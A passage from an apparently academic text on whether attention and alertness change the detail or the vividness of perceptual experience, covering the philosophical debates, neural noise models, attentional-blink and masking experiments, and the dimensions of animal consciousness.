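Representationalists now often use *determinacy* to connect attention with detail. Vermilion is more determinate than red, because everything vermilion is red but not everything red is vermilion. Lopez, in *Attention and Representational Precision*, gives the example of a mug on a desk. When you look straight at the mug and attend to it, you see its specific shade of red and a small dent in its rim. If you turn to your computer screen, the mug looks less crisp, and you may not be able to tell whether it is vermilion or maroon. A representationalist can say the mug looks less crisp because your experience now presents it only as red.

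Bence Nanay and Stazicker both defend views of this kind. Nanay (2011) uses his to answer an objection from ambiguous figures, which can look different even when nothing on the page has changed. He replies that the two experiences represent the same properties, but one represents them more determinately. He claims more generally that attention "makes, or tries to make, the attended property more determinate."

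The words "tries to" matter because attention might fail to make a property more determinate. The experience may already present an exact shade, or the light may be too poor to reveal one. If the experience changes anyway, greater determinacy can't explain the change. Ganson and Bronner (2013), in *Visual Prominence and Representationalism*, discuss the common objection that attention can make a thing more prominent without altering content. They argue that research on attention casts doubt on earlier versions of the objection but also suggests another way to develop it.

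### Block and Fink on phenomenal precision

Block distinguishes several things "detail" might mean in *Attention may not increase representational precision* (2015). *Acuity*, or spatial resolution, is the ability to tell apart things that are close together, such as two dots. *Representational precision* is how narrow a range of values an experience allows, as with the ranges of contrast in his earlier example. Granularity includes both.

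Block adds *phenomenal precision*, which is the crispness of how something appears. Experiencing a colour as crimson is more precise than experiencing it as red. A strict representationalist thinks that crispness merely reflects the width of the represented range. Block thinks that attention can make an appearance crisper while the range stays the same width. If so, an experience could become sharper in one respect without its content narrowing.

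The philosopher Sascha Benjamin Fink objects, in *On the notion of “phenomenal precision”* (2015), that the idea threatens to be either contradictory or trivial. Suppose you are looking at a dark red square. You experience it as red, but presumably also as one exact shade, which Fink calls cayenne66. He considers what its phenomenal precision could be:

- If both descriptions count, a single experience has two precisions. It may have even more, because you might also experience the square as coloured, or just as something.
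- If only the most specific description counts, and every experience of colour includes an exact shade, then all experiences of colour are equally precise.
- If only the most general description counts, they are again all equally precise, since nearly everything appears as *something*.

The solution Fink offers is to allow *solely generic* experiences, in which a thing looks red without looking any exact shade. But he thinks this is awkward for Block's argument from Sperling's experiment, because people might then have experienced the unreported letters only as letters of some kind. Fink adds that experiences seem to resemble images. We can say that a cat is on a mat without saying what the cat is doing, but a picture has to show a particular cat in a particular position.

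In his reply, *Solely Generic Phenomenology*, Block (2015) says that he never ruled out such experiences. Even a picture can leave details open, as when an impressionist paints a hand in broad strokes without showing how many fingers it has. Similarly, a distant object may look red without looking any exact shade of red. Block only doubts that experience can be generic in every respect. When people imagine walking out through a garden gate to post a letter and are then asked which way they turned, they apparently don't answer that there was no particular direction. He acknowledges that they might make up an answer when asked, and that it would take an experiment to find out.

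Block also accepts that one experience can have several precisions. We may see both the fear in a face and the face's colours, and our experience may be more precise about one than the other. But he sees no reason to think that an experience has endlessly many precisions. An animal could see the exact shade of the square without also seeing it as red, as coloured or as something.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but we still need a way to measure phenomenal precision. Fink suggests measuring it by the smallest differences people can notice in good conditions. Block rejects this because people can sometimes tell things apart without a difference in how each one appears, as when two strings slightly out of tune with each other make a throbbing sound when played together. He also thinks two colours might look slightly different to someone who can't detect the difference. He prefers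 to ask how far a stimulus can change, in ideal conditions, without changing what the experience is like. But he has no independent account of ideal conditions, and his method requires us to already know when experiences differ.

We therefore can't yet say whether the R could look crisper to one reader while both experiences allow the same range of blacks. Fink also mentions the possibility that our experiences are always specific and only our judgements about them are vague. The drowsy reader might then see the same exact shade of black as the alert one, but be able to say only that it looks dark.

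### A task that finer vision makes harder

Attention makes vision finer in at least some cases, and the clearest evidence comes from a task in which finer vision is a disadvantage. In *Attention improves or impairs visual performance by enhancing spatial resolution*, Yeshurun and Carrasco (1998) showed observers two wide fields of short slanted lines on each trial, one after the other, each for about 40 milliseconds. One field contained a small patch of nine lines that slanted the other way, and observers said which field it was.

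On half the trials, a small green bar flashed in advance where the patch would appear. A bar also appeared before the field without a patch, so it didn't reveal the answer. On the other trials, long lines above and below the whole field replaced the bar and gave no information about the patch's location.

Without the bar, the 28 observers were most accurate when the patch was 5 degrees from the centre of their gaze, even though people see the finest detail at the centre. To find the patch, they have to see areas of texture, and very fine vision picks out the separate lines instead. The bar helped them further out, where vision is too coarse for the task, but made them less accurate within about 1 degree of the centre, where vision was already too fine.

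Yeshurun and Carrasco then changed the viewing distance. When 20 observers sat at half the original distance, so that the lines looked twice as large, the bar worsened performance out to 5 degrees from the centre. When 23 observers sat at four times the original distance, it worsened performance only out to 0.66 degrees. The same bar could therefore help or hinder people at the same distance from the centre, depending on the scale of the texture. This pattern is hard to explain unless attention made their vision finer.

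This supports a close link between attention and detail, but a sudden flash attracts attention automatically. Block cites later work by Barbot and colleagues (2012), which found that voluntary attention is more flexible and can raise or lower sensitivity to fine detail, whichever helps with the task. A person can apparently attend more closely to a texture and see it less finely, so attention isn't the same as finer resolution. None of these experiments shows whether the texture also looked more vivid, because they measured accuracy.

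### Whether attention narrows the range

Attention could improve spatial resolution without improving representational precision. Block argues that we should expect this when people attend to a *place*. To narrow the range of colours that an experience allows, the visual system would have to suppress some colours, and knowing where something will appear doesn't help determine which ones. But someone attending to a *feature*, such as the red of a coat they are looking for in a crowd, can usefully suppress other colours everywhere.

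He also cites an experiment by Asplund and colleagues (2014) on the *attentional blink*. When people spot one target in a rapid stream of pictures, they often miss another that follows 200 to 400 milliseconds later, because the first has taken up their attention. Participants reported the colour of the later target on a wheel of 180 colours. Their answers were much more scattered during the blink. A statistical model separated the answers into random guesses and those close to the correct colour. The blink increased guessing but didn't make the other answers less exact. The same happened with faces.

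If this is right, people can lose attention without losing precision. But Lopez points out that when participants did see the later target, they may have had some attention left for it. She also warns against treating the spread of answers across trials as a measure of how precise each experience was. Precise experiences could vary widely from trial to trial, and imprecise ones could lead to similar answers.

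Lopez doubts that resolution and precision are as separate as Block suggests. Suppose a row of dots looks like a solid line to someone who isn't attending to it. If her experience represents only something dark between the two ends, it could still be accurate with one dot missing. An experience that presents each dot in its place is accurate in fewer circumstances. So seeing finer spatial detail can narrow the range of circumstances in which an experience is accurate, at least for properties such as position and shape.

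### Gain and noise

Whether a stronger neural response must bring finer detail is partly a mathematical question. In the earlier toy model of cells responding to the slanting leg of the R, quadrupling the response halved the error in judging the leg's angle. That result depended on an assumption about noise.

Let the leg have angle *θ*, and let neuron *i* fire *g* *f*ᵢ(*θ*) times on average. Here *f*ᵢ is the neuron's *tuning curve*, which describes how its response varies with the angle, and *g* is the *gain*, which multiplies the responses of all the neurons. We want to know how well their activity distinguishes one angle from another very close to it:

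1. Suppose the noise is *Poisson*, which means that the variance of a neuron's response equals its average. The logarithm of the probability of *n* spikes is then *n* log(*g* *f*ᵢ) − *g* *f*ᵢ, plus a term that doesn't depend on the angle.
2. Take the rate at which this changes with the angle, which is *f*ᵢ′(*n* − *g* *f*ᵢ)/*f*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ′ is the slope of the tuning curve.
3. Square this rate and average it over the noise. Since the average of (*n* − *g* *f*ᵢ)² is the variance, *g* *f*ᵢ, the result is *g* *f*ᵢ′²/*f*ᵢ.
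4. If the neurons' noise is independent, add up the results for all of them.

The total is the *Fisher information*:

*I*(*θ*) = *g* Σ *f*ᵢ′²/*f*ᵢ.

No unbiased estimate of the angle from the activity can have a typical error smaller than 1/√*I*. Quadrupling the gain quadruples *I*, which halves the smallest difference in angle the neurons can reliably signal.

Now suppose instead that the noise has a standard deviation of *g* *s*ᵢ, so that it grows in proportion to the gain. If the noise is normally distributed and *s*ᵢ doesn't depend on the angle, the information is

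*I*(*θ*) = Σ (*g* *f*ᵢ′)²/(*g* *s*ᵢ)² = Σ *f*ᵢ′²/*s*ᵢ².

The gain cancels out. A single neuron with invented figures shows why:

| | Average spikes | Extra spikes per degree | Standard deviation of noise | Tilt that matches the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original response | 25 | 1 | 5 | 5° |
| Gain × 4, Poisson noise | 100 | 4 | 10 | 2.5° |
| Gain × 4, noise in proportion | 100 | 4 | 20 | 5° |

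In both of the lower rows, the neuron responds four times as strongly, but its response indicates the angle more reliably only with Poisson noise. In the other row, the noise grows as much as the signal, just as turning up a radio also turns up any hiss in the broadcast.

In an experiment that Block describes, Ling and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge the overall direction of moving dots, and added noise by making the dots move in more varied directions. Attending to the right place improved people's judgements when there was little noise, but not when there was a lot. We should expect this if attention increases gain, because a higher gain amplifies the noise in the display along with the signal.

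The pattern appears in a model where the neurons have internal noise with a fixed standard deviation of 1, and noise from the display grows in proportion to the gain, *g*. If the display noise has a standard deviation of *a* at a gain of 1, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to √(*a*² + 1/*g*²).

| Display noise, *a* | Smallest difference at gain 1 | At gain 2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
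| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 21% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 4% |

Attending to a particular *direction* did help people in noisy displays, which suggests that it also narrowed the neurons' tuning. Discrimination can therefore improve without a stronger response. In a reply to Block that Lopez reports, the philosopher Trey Boone argues that attending to a place does make representations more precise when there is little external noise, because a stronger signal stands out better from the noise inside the brain. This is consistent with the mathematics, in which the link between strength and grain depends on the kind of noise and does not hold by definition.

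### From neurons to experience

These results don't show that an experience can become stronger at fixed content. To show that, we would have to add that a higher gain makes an experience more vivid, which a representationalist can deny. She might say that vividness depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Then an increase in gain would be felt only if it raised that ratio, which would also improve discrimination.

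Fisher information also measures what an ideal observer could work out from the neurons' activity, which may be more than the person experiences. Even when a higher gain leaves the grain of an experience unchanged, it could still change the content by making the letter look darker against the page.

The mathematics rules out the argument that a stronger experience *must* have finer content because a stronger neural response always carries finer information. If the alert reader's neurons respond more strongly to the R but their noise increases in proportion, she could be exactly as good as the drowsy reader at telling the R from near copies. The equations don't settle whether her experience of the letter would be stronger.

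Ling's noisy displays would be a good way to test this. Attending to the right place doesn't help people judge the direction of very noisy dots. If they still said the attended dots struck them more, even after the experimenter had matched the displays for apparent contrast, that would be some evidence that strength can increase without finer grain. If the attended dots struck them no more than the others, the signal-to-noise view would be more plausible.

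### Few contents or many

The kind of noise also determines what happens when someone concentrates on one thing. Suppose a reader looks at the four letters of the word ROSE, and her neurons have a total gain of 12 to divide among them. At first each letter gets 3. Then she concentrates on the R, which gets 9, while the others get 1 each. In terms of the earlier illustration, with gain standing in for weight, the R's focus rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and concentration rises from 0.25 to 0.58. The effect on detail varies:

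| How noise depends on gain | Error for the R, compared with before | Error for each other letter | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.33 | 3 | Rises from 36 to 84 |
| Poisson | 0.58 | 1.73 | Stays at 12 |
| Grows in proportion | 1 | 1 | Stays at 4 |

The totals assume that each letter provides one unit of information at a gain of 1. With Poisson noise, concentrating on the R lets the reader see it in finer detail, but she loses as much information about the other letters as she gains about the R. If the noise stays the same as the gain changes, she gains more than she loses. Content changes in both cases, so we can't use either to test whether concentration matters by itself. If the noise grows in proportion to the gain, she could concentrate on the R without changing how finely she sees any of the letters.

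In the other cases, an experimenter might be able to compensate for the loss of detail by showing the less attended letter for longer. With Poisson noise, information increases in proportion to both gain and time, so a letter with a gain of 1 would provide as much information in 300 milliseconds as a letter with a gain of 3 provides in 100. The reader could then judge both shapes equally well, although one had much more of her attention. If one letter still struck her more strongly, the available detail couldn't explain the difference, but the experimenter would also have to rule out an effect of how long each letter seemed to last.

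## Experiments on graded awareness and matched performance

An experimenter has to ask a reader whether one of two equally detailed letters strikes her more strongly, and her answer may be hard to interpret. Psychologists have approached this problem in two ways. Some ask people to rate how visible a stimulus was and check whether the ratings spread along the scale or bunch at its ends. Others look for two conditions in which people perform a task equally well but report seeing more in one than in the other.

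### Ratings during the attentional blink

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used the attentional blink to test whether people can partly see a word that closely follows another target. Participants rated the visibility of the second target on a 21-point scale, and most ratings fell near one end or the other. Participants either identified a word shown during the blink as well as they identified words outside it, or didn't detect it at all.

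This result is relevant to our two readers, who both see the R. If broadcasting can vary in strength once it starts, like a laser, and isn't all-or-nothing, like a light switch, then words that people only just saw during the attentional blink should have seemed fainter than words with no competition. Apparently they didn't, which favours the switch. But people may have seen exactly the words for which they had enough attention left, in which case the experiment never compared two seen words that received different amounts of attention.

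Dehaene (2026), lecturing at the Collège de France, still presents the attentional blink as evidence of a sudden transition. He bases this partly on recordings of the brain's electrical activity that he published with Sergent and Sylvain Baillet in 2005. Seen and unseen words evoked the same early responses, at about 96 and 180 milliseconds. The responses diverged suddenly at about 270 milliseconds, and in the late waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds, the difference was all or none.

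Other researchers think the ratings bunched because of how the experimenters collected them. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, compared different ways of reporting in a visual task and defended the view that perception is a continuum of clarity. A scale with 21 unlabelled steps may also be too hard to use, so that people resort to its two ends. The Perceptual Awareness Scale (PAS) has only four steps, each with a description. Eiserbeck, Enge and colleagues (2021), in *Graded Visual Consciousness During the Attentional Blink*, used it with 32 people who had to report the gender of a face that appeared as the second target. The ratings were graded. Lopez reports that low ratings were more common when the face closely followed the first target, and high ratings were more common when it came later. Several of the brain's electrical responses, including a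 late one, also changed gradually with the ratings, which conflicts with Dehaene's view.

Neither pattern of ratings shows directly what the experiences were like. Suppose the strength of an experience varied evenly between 0 and 10 from trial to trial. A person who chose the bottom of the scale for anything below 4.5 and the top for anything above 5.5 would put 90% of her ratings at the ends, even though her experience was graded. And someone whose experience was all or none might use the middle of the scale when she wasn't sure what she had seen.

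Some experimenters avoid rating scales by asking people to reproduce what they saw, as in the experiment with the wheel of 180 colours. Its results seemed to show that during the attentional blink, people either saw a colour as precisely as usual or guessed. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reaches the opposite conclusion from data on 112 adults in four tasks, which included the attentional blink, masking and Sperling's letter task. It fits the data from all four with a model in which the signal varies along a single continuum.

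Equal steps around a colour wheel aren't equal steps in how similar colours look, and the model takes this into account. Green and blue, for example, look about equally unlike a red target, though one is further from it round the wheel. A person with a weak signal will therefore make large errors that scatter almost evenly over the distant colours and look just like guesses. In *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues also asked people to reproduce what they saw, and found that awareness during the blink can be gradual in some conditions and discrete in others.

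Even if the continuum is real, it is a continuum in how closely people can reproduce a colour. A person whose answer is 60 degrees off may well have had a less specific experience, which would be a difference in content.

### Levels of processing

Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, suggest that both sides could be right, because awareness of simple features such as colours and shapes arises gradually, while awareness of meaning arises all at once. Someone walking towards a sign in the fog, for example, may slowly come to see the stem and the leg of an R but recognise the letter in an instant. This would explain why Sergent and Dehaene, who used words, found two clusters.

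The level-of-processing proposal fits Eiserbeck's findings on faces less well. Lopez points out that recognising a face seems to be a high-level achievement, so the proposal would predict that people either see a face or don't. Eiserbeck and her colleagues answer that faces, unlike words, vary continuously from one to another. This is a fair point, but it means that level of processing alone doesn't determine whether awareness is graded, and the proposal also needs a rule about which high-level categories have sharp boundaries. Lopez also suggests that the sudden change may be in access to the information that something is a word, not in the experience of the word.

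*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* describes a neater way to separate the levels. Participants watch moving rectangles and count the large black ones that cross the middle of the screen, while lines in the background form an abstract face. One group knows nothing about the lines, another knows there will be lines, and a third knows the lines make a face. All three groups look at the same display and do the same task, so they should differ only in what they are aware of in the background: nothing, lines, or a face.

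This design fixes the stimulus but lets content vary, since a person who sees a face sees something that a person who sees only lines does not. The proposal it helps to test doesn't hold content fixed either. Windey and Cleeremans may be right that shapes emerge gradually and meanings suddenly, but both of our readers have already recognised the R, and the proposal doesn't address whether one of them could be more aware of it.

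### What a rating measures

Lopez's ambiguity between a faint experience of a letter and a full-blown experience of a faint letter comes from what Matthias Michel calls a *coordination problem*. If a scale is our only access to the thing it is supposed to measure, we can't check whether it tracks that thing or something else. Early thermometer makers had a similar problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to measure temperature, which they could do only with thermometers. They made progress partly by comparing thermometers that worked in different ways. There is no obvious equivalent for visibility ratings, because every other way of finding out how conscious someone is of a letter also relies on what she says or does.

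The problem is especially clear with the PAS, because the descriptions of its steps mention content. The second step is often called a "brief glimpse". *Neural Correlates of Subjective Awareness for Natural Scene Categorization* explains that a person who chooses it has had some visual experience, but not of anything that would help her with the task. The next step is an "almost clear" experience, in which she sees something relevant. Someone who moves from the second step to the third has, by definition, gained content. In *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception*, participants used every step of the scale, and their accuracy differed from step to step.

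This makes the PAS good for distinguishing people who saw nothing from people who saw a little. It also means that our two readers should both choose "clearly seen" if they follow the instructions, even if the R strikes one of them much more than the other. So ratings on this scale, whether graded or identical, are poor evidence about whether consciousness comes in degrees at fixed content.

### Equal accuracy, different reports

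If ratings follow how much people can tell about a stimulus, it makes sense to hold that constant and see whether the ratings still differ. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco recommend this for brain research in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*. People usually perform better when they are conscious of a stimulus than when they aren't, so a scientist who simply compares the two conditions may mistake the brain activity behind good perception for the activity behind consciousness.

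They prefer d-prime to the percentage of correct answers as a measure of performance. Suppose a reader has to say whether a letter is an R or a near copy. If *H* is the proportion of real Rs that she calls an R, and *F* is the proportion of copies that she calls an R, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A reader with *H* = 69% and *F* = 31% has a d-prime of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Another reader, who says "R" more readily, might have *H* = 84% and *F* = 50%. Her d-prime is 1 − 0, which is also 1. The two are equally good at telling the letters apart.

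Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, tried to vary awareness without varying performance. People with *blindsight*, which can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, make accurate guesses about things they say they don't see. Lau and Passingham looked for a milder version in healthy people. They briefly showed a white square or diamond, then a mask, a larger figure whose inner edge fitted around the shape's outline. Participants said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or guessed.

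This kind of mask impairs performance most at intermediate delays, so a short delay and a long one can give the same accuracy. Bownds (2006) reproduces the main results in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*. Accuracy was very similar whether the mask started 33 or 100 milliseconds after the target, but at 33 milliseconds participants were more likely to say they had guessed. The only brain region more active at the longer delay was in the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

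The scans showed no difference between the two delays in any visual area, but this doesn't establish that people saw the same thing at both. Two patterns of activity can add up to the same total and represent different things, and there is good reason to think these did.

### Little black triangles

Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, noticed that the display looks different at the two delays. When the mask follows within about 40 milliseconds, the visual system fuses the target and mask into one image. The target's outline disappears into the mask, but four small black triangles of background remain, and observers can infer from their positions whether the target was a square or a diamond. At 100 milliseconds, observers see the shape itself. Participants could therefore be equally accurate at both delays while relying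 on different evidence, and they would naturally say "guessed" more often when they had to infer the shape.

They ran three experiments:

| Experiment | Observers | Task | "Seen" reports where performance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Square or diamond | Fewer at 35 ms than at 105 ms |
| 2 | 22 | Which column of dots has one missing | About equal at 28 and 250 ms, and at 56 and 112 ms |
| 3 | 11 | As in 2, with different wording | Much higher overall, so no useful comparison |

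The first experiment reproduced the original result. In the second, the missing dot was the only cue at every delay, and the difference in awareness disappeared. This supports their explanation but isn't decisive, because the second experiment changed the stimuli as well as removing the extra cue, and at the shortest delays people still reported seeing less than their accuracy would suggest, perhaps because the displays looked crowded.

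Even without the triangles in the display, two delays that give equal accuracy for shape could give unequal accuracy for brightness because, as *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* explains, the delay at which a mask works best depends on which feature of the target people are judging. Koster, Mattler and Albrecht (2020), in *Visual experience forms a multidimensional pattern*, likewise conclude that what people experience under this kind of mask varies in several ways that no single measure captures.

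### Criteria and imperfect matches

The third experiment changed only the instructions. In the second, observers pressed one button if they "actually saw" the target; in the third, they pressed it if they *thought* they saw it. Reports of seeing the target rose sharply, while performance stayed about the same. Presumably the new wording lowered the *criterion*, or how much evidence people wanted before they would say they had seen something, rather than making their experience more vivid.

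Lau and Passingham gave the same instructions at both delays, so a change of wording can't explain their result. But people can apply different standards to stimuli that look different. For example, they might think that seeing a set of little triangles doesn't count as "seeing a square". A difference in reports at equal performance is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a rating.

Performance may not have been equal either. Suppose one group is right about 75% of squares and 75% of diamonds, and another is right about 95% of squares but only 55% of diamonds, because its members tend to answer "square". Both groups score 75% overall, but the first has a d-prime of about 1.35 and the second about 1.77. In one replication of Lau and Passingham's experiment, the difference in awareness disappeared when the experimenters used a measure of performance that such a bias doesn't affect.

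Chance adds to the uncertainty, because each of Jannati and Di Lollo's observers did 84 trials at each delay. If an observer's true d-prime was 1 at two delays, the difference between her two measured values would have a margin of error of about ±0.8. Averaging over 30 observers reduces this to about ±0.15. So performance at the two delays may be well matched for the group as a whole but for hardly any of its members, and we can't say that a particular observer saw the shapes equally well at both delays.

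### When less attention brings higher ratings

Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues (2011) compared patterns that people attended to more with patterns that they attended to less. Attention usually improves discrimination, so to keep d-prime equal, the less attended pattern needs some other advantage, such as higher contrast. With d-prime matched, people rated the more attended pattern as less visible. In detection tasks, they were also more reluctant to say that an attended pattern was there.

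Rahnev and his colleagues explained this by supposing that attention makes the brain's signals less variable. A simple version of the model shows how that could lower the ratings. Let patterns that lean right produce a signal that averages *μ*, and let patterns that lean left produce one that averages −*μ*, with a standard deviation of *σ* in both cases. The person judges the tilt from the sign of the signal, and she calls the pattern visible if the signal is further from zero than some cut-off. The figures here are invented:

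| Pattern | *μ* | *σ* | Cut-off | Correct | Called visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attended | 1 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Less attended | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 84% | 38% |
| Less attended, cut-off raised in proportion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 84% | 16% |

D-prime is 2 in every row, since the averages for left and right are two standard deviations apart. In the second row the signal and the noise have both grown by half, so the signal carries no more information about the tilt, but it passes the cut-off more than twice as often. People could avoid this by raising the cut-off for less attended patterns, as in the third row, but their ratings suggest that they don't raise it enough.

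Here the reports differ because the signals change while the criterion stays fixed, so people have not merely become more willing to answer "visible". *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* defends matched performance by arguing that models of this kind can explain a difference in awareness without making it a trivial effect of where people set their criteria.

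The effect may be trivial if the cut-off belongs to the decision about which button to press, since the two patterns may then have looked equally vivid. But the less attended patterns may really have been more vivid if the cut-off belongs to the process that produces experience, as the threshold in Dijkstra and Fleming's model partly does for the impression that something is real. *On objective and subjective visual perception* (Knotts 2019) discusses this second possibility as *subjective inflation*, in which people who can give a stimulus little attention seem to themselves to see more than their performance would justify.

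Inflation would be awkward for Lopez, who thinks that more attention typically brings more consciousness. Morales could accept it more easily, since he denies that the strength of an experience is attention. But a representationalist can explain it more simply than either. If the experimenter raised the less attended pattern's contrast to match d-prime, that pattern may just have looked higher in contrast.

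### Whether equal d-prime means equal content

The same doubt applies to Lau and Passingham's shapes and Rahnev's patterns. Equal d-primes on one task don't guarantee equal content, because an experience includes much more than one task tests. Our readers might have the same d-prime for telling the R from a copy with a longer leg, even though only one notices that the ink is slightly brown.

In *Perceptual versus attentional impairments of conscious access*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence so far that this happens, at least in the brain. They showed 30 people three black discs with notches cut out. When the notches line up, a triangle seems to appear between the discs, though none is drawn. Participants watched a rapid stream of images containing two targets and said whether they had seen a triangle in each. In one condition, a mask interfered with the second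 target. In another, there was no mask, but the second target came 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first, during the attentional blink.

Noorman and colleagues matched performance unusually carefully. They adjusted the contrast of the mask for each person until that person performed as well with the mask as in the attentional blink. They also compared how well people's confidence tracked whether they were right. Both matched conditions appeared in the same block of trials, so that nobody would judge one against a much easier or harder task. The results supported a match on both measures. The performance data were about 4.3 times as likely if the conditions were equal as if they weren't, and the confidence data about 4 times as likely.

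They then trained a computer program to tell from the brain's electrical activity what the second target contained:

| Information in the brain's activity | Time after the target | Masking compared with the blink |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts are light and dark | 75–95 ms | No clear difference |
| Whether there is an illusory triangle | 200–250 ms | Weaker with the mask |
| Whether there is an illusory triangle | 375–475 ms | No clear difference |

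People reported the illusory triangle equally well during the attentional blink and behind the mask, but at one stage their brains carried more information about it during the blink. The display also contained short white lines that could line up to form a second triangle, which participants didn't have to report. The mask also reduced information about these lines, while the blink left most of it intact. Testing how well people judged the illusory triangle could not have revealed that difference.

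It doesn't follow that people experienced more in the blink. The later activity was about the same in the two conditions and followed performance more closely, and on a workspace theory the later activity is what matters for experience. On a theory that places experience in the visual areas, people in the blink had richer experiences than they could report. So even though performance and confidence matched, whether the contents matched depends on which theory of consciousness is true. The experiment also can't tell us whether experience was more vivid in one condition, because participants rated their confidence in their answers and not how vivid their experience was.

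An experimenter could respond by testing more features. If people had equal d-primes for the letter's slant, thickness, position and blackness, it would be much harder to argue that its look differed in some way that mattered. But even a complete set of tests would miss some differences. Suppose every letter on the page looks a little darker to one reader than to another. The contents of their experiences differ, but they can tell the letters apart equally well, because d-prime depends on how far apart two looks are compared with the noise, and shifting both looks by the same amount doesn't change it.

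Unequal d-primes don't prove that contents differ, either. A drowsy reader who sees the broken foot of the R may still press the wrong button, or forget what he saw before he is asked. Matching d-prime is therefore a useful check on differences in detail, as long as the experimenter also checks how things look to people and gives them no chance to forget.

### A design for a true minimal pair

A good test would change how alert a person is without changing which part of the scene she attends to. If she attends more to one of two letters on the screen, any difference in how strongly she experiences them might be due to attention. Testing her when rested and again after a sleepless night avoids this problem, but she then has to remember how strongly she experienced a letter the day before.

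A warning sound might solve both problems, because it makes people more alert for a moment without directing them to a particular place. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Show an R twice in the same place, a few seconds apart, with a warning sound just before one of the two. Use no masks, so that the letter can't merge with anything.
2. Adjust the contrast, size and duration of one letter until the person finds that the two look equally dark and large and seem to last equally long.
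3. On separate trials, ask about one feature at a time, such as the slant of the leg or the break in its foot. Collect enough answers to match d-prime for every feature in each person, and check that her answers to the matching questions are equally variable in the two conditions.
4. On the remaining trials, ask which R struck her more. On half of these, ask which struck her less, in case she simply tends to choose the letter that came with the sound.
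5. Mix in pairs where the sound comes too late to make her more alert, and pairs where one letter really is darker.

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because the person doesn't need a fixed standard for what counts as "clearly seen". *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* lists comparisons of visibility among the accepted subjective measures. Here the question must be about how strongly the letters strike her, because "which was more visible?" would prompt her to compare their contrast again.

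The late sounds would show whether she was responding to her own alertness or only to having heard something. The darker letters would show whether she uses "struck me more" to mean "looked darker". If she reliably chose the letter after the early sound over the one with the late sound, even though the two looked the same and she could discriminate their features equally well, a representationalist would have to name some feature of the R that the tests had left out. If she chose each letter half the time, over enough trials to reveal even a small preference, then being briefly more alert would have made no difference to how strongly she experienced the same letter.

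## Graded and partial experience in animals and artificial systems

Experimenters can't ask a crow which of two letters it experienced more strongly, as they can a person. With some animals and machines, it isn't clear that there is any experience at all. As with Sperling's letters, calling a jellyfish partly conscious might mean that its experiences are faint, that they contain very little, or that there is no fact about whether it has any.

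### Five dimensions of animal experience

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, propose describing each species by a profile with five dimensions, and suggest tests for each:

| Dimension | What varies | One test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much an animal perceives with a given sense, how finely, and how well it sorts what it perceives | Can it learn to respond differently to very similar things? |
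| Evaluative richness | How many things affect how good or bad it feels, and how small a change it takes | Does it weigh different needs against each other? |
| Unity | Whether its experiences at one time belong to a single perspective | Can it use with one eye what it learned with the other? |
| Temporality | How far its experience flows, and connects with a remembered past and an imagined future | Does it plan for needs it doesn't yet have? |
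| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Does it recognise a mark in a mirror as a mark on its own body? |

They don't combine the dimensions into a score. An elephant probably has much richer experiences of smell than a human and less detailed experiences of sight, and they think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. Some rankings are still possible, since one animal could be ahead of another on every dimension.

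Most of the dimensions can't vary unless the content does too. An animal with richer perception perceives more things or finer differences. One that sees leaves moving, rather than a series of still scenes, also perceives their motion. One that is aware of itself is aware of something extra. Evaluative richness, too, is mainly about how many changes an animal feels as good or bad and how finely it tells them apart.

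Unity is harder to classify. Birds lack the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain. When a pigeon learns about something in the lower front part of one eye's view, which guides its pecking, it can sometimes apply what it learned when using the other eye. Nearly all pigeons fail to do this for things in the upper and side parts of the view. Suppose two birds each have a grain in view of one eye and a hawk in view of the other. In the first bird, a single subject sees both, while in the second, one subject sees the grain and another sees the hawk.

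The two birds' experiences have the same total content. But the first bird has a single subject, and neither of the second bird's two subjects sees everything that subject sees, so no two subjects match in content. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) explain in *Counting Subjects* that when experiences are unified, there is something it is like to have them together. Only the first bird has this unity, but that doesn't make it any more aware of the grain.

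None of the five dimensions is vividness, the best candidate for a degree of consciousness. An animal could see poorly, make only crude evaluations and have no sense of itself, and still feel overwhelming pain. Birch and colleagues don't claim to capture every way in which experience varies, so someone could add vividness as a sixth dimension, but it would be hard to measure.

When an animal weighs one need against another, its choices can show how strong its feelings are relative to one another, but not how strong they are overall. In one experiment, rats entered a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution, and they put up with lower temperatures when the drink was sweeter. Suppose that a rat's pleasure from the drink has a strength of 6 and its discomfort from the cold has a strength of 4, so it goes in. If everything the rat felt were half as strong, the pleasure would be 3 and the discomfort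 2, and it would still go in.

### How experience might have begun

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, argues that experience arose gradually, like the rest of animal life. His account goes roughly as follows:

1. Every living cell senses some of its surroundings and responds in ways that serve its needs. This gives even a bacterium some of the ingredients of a point of view.
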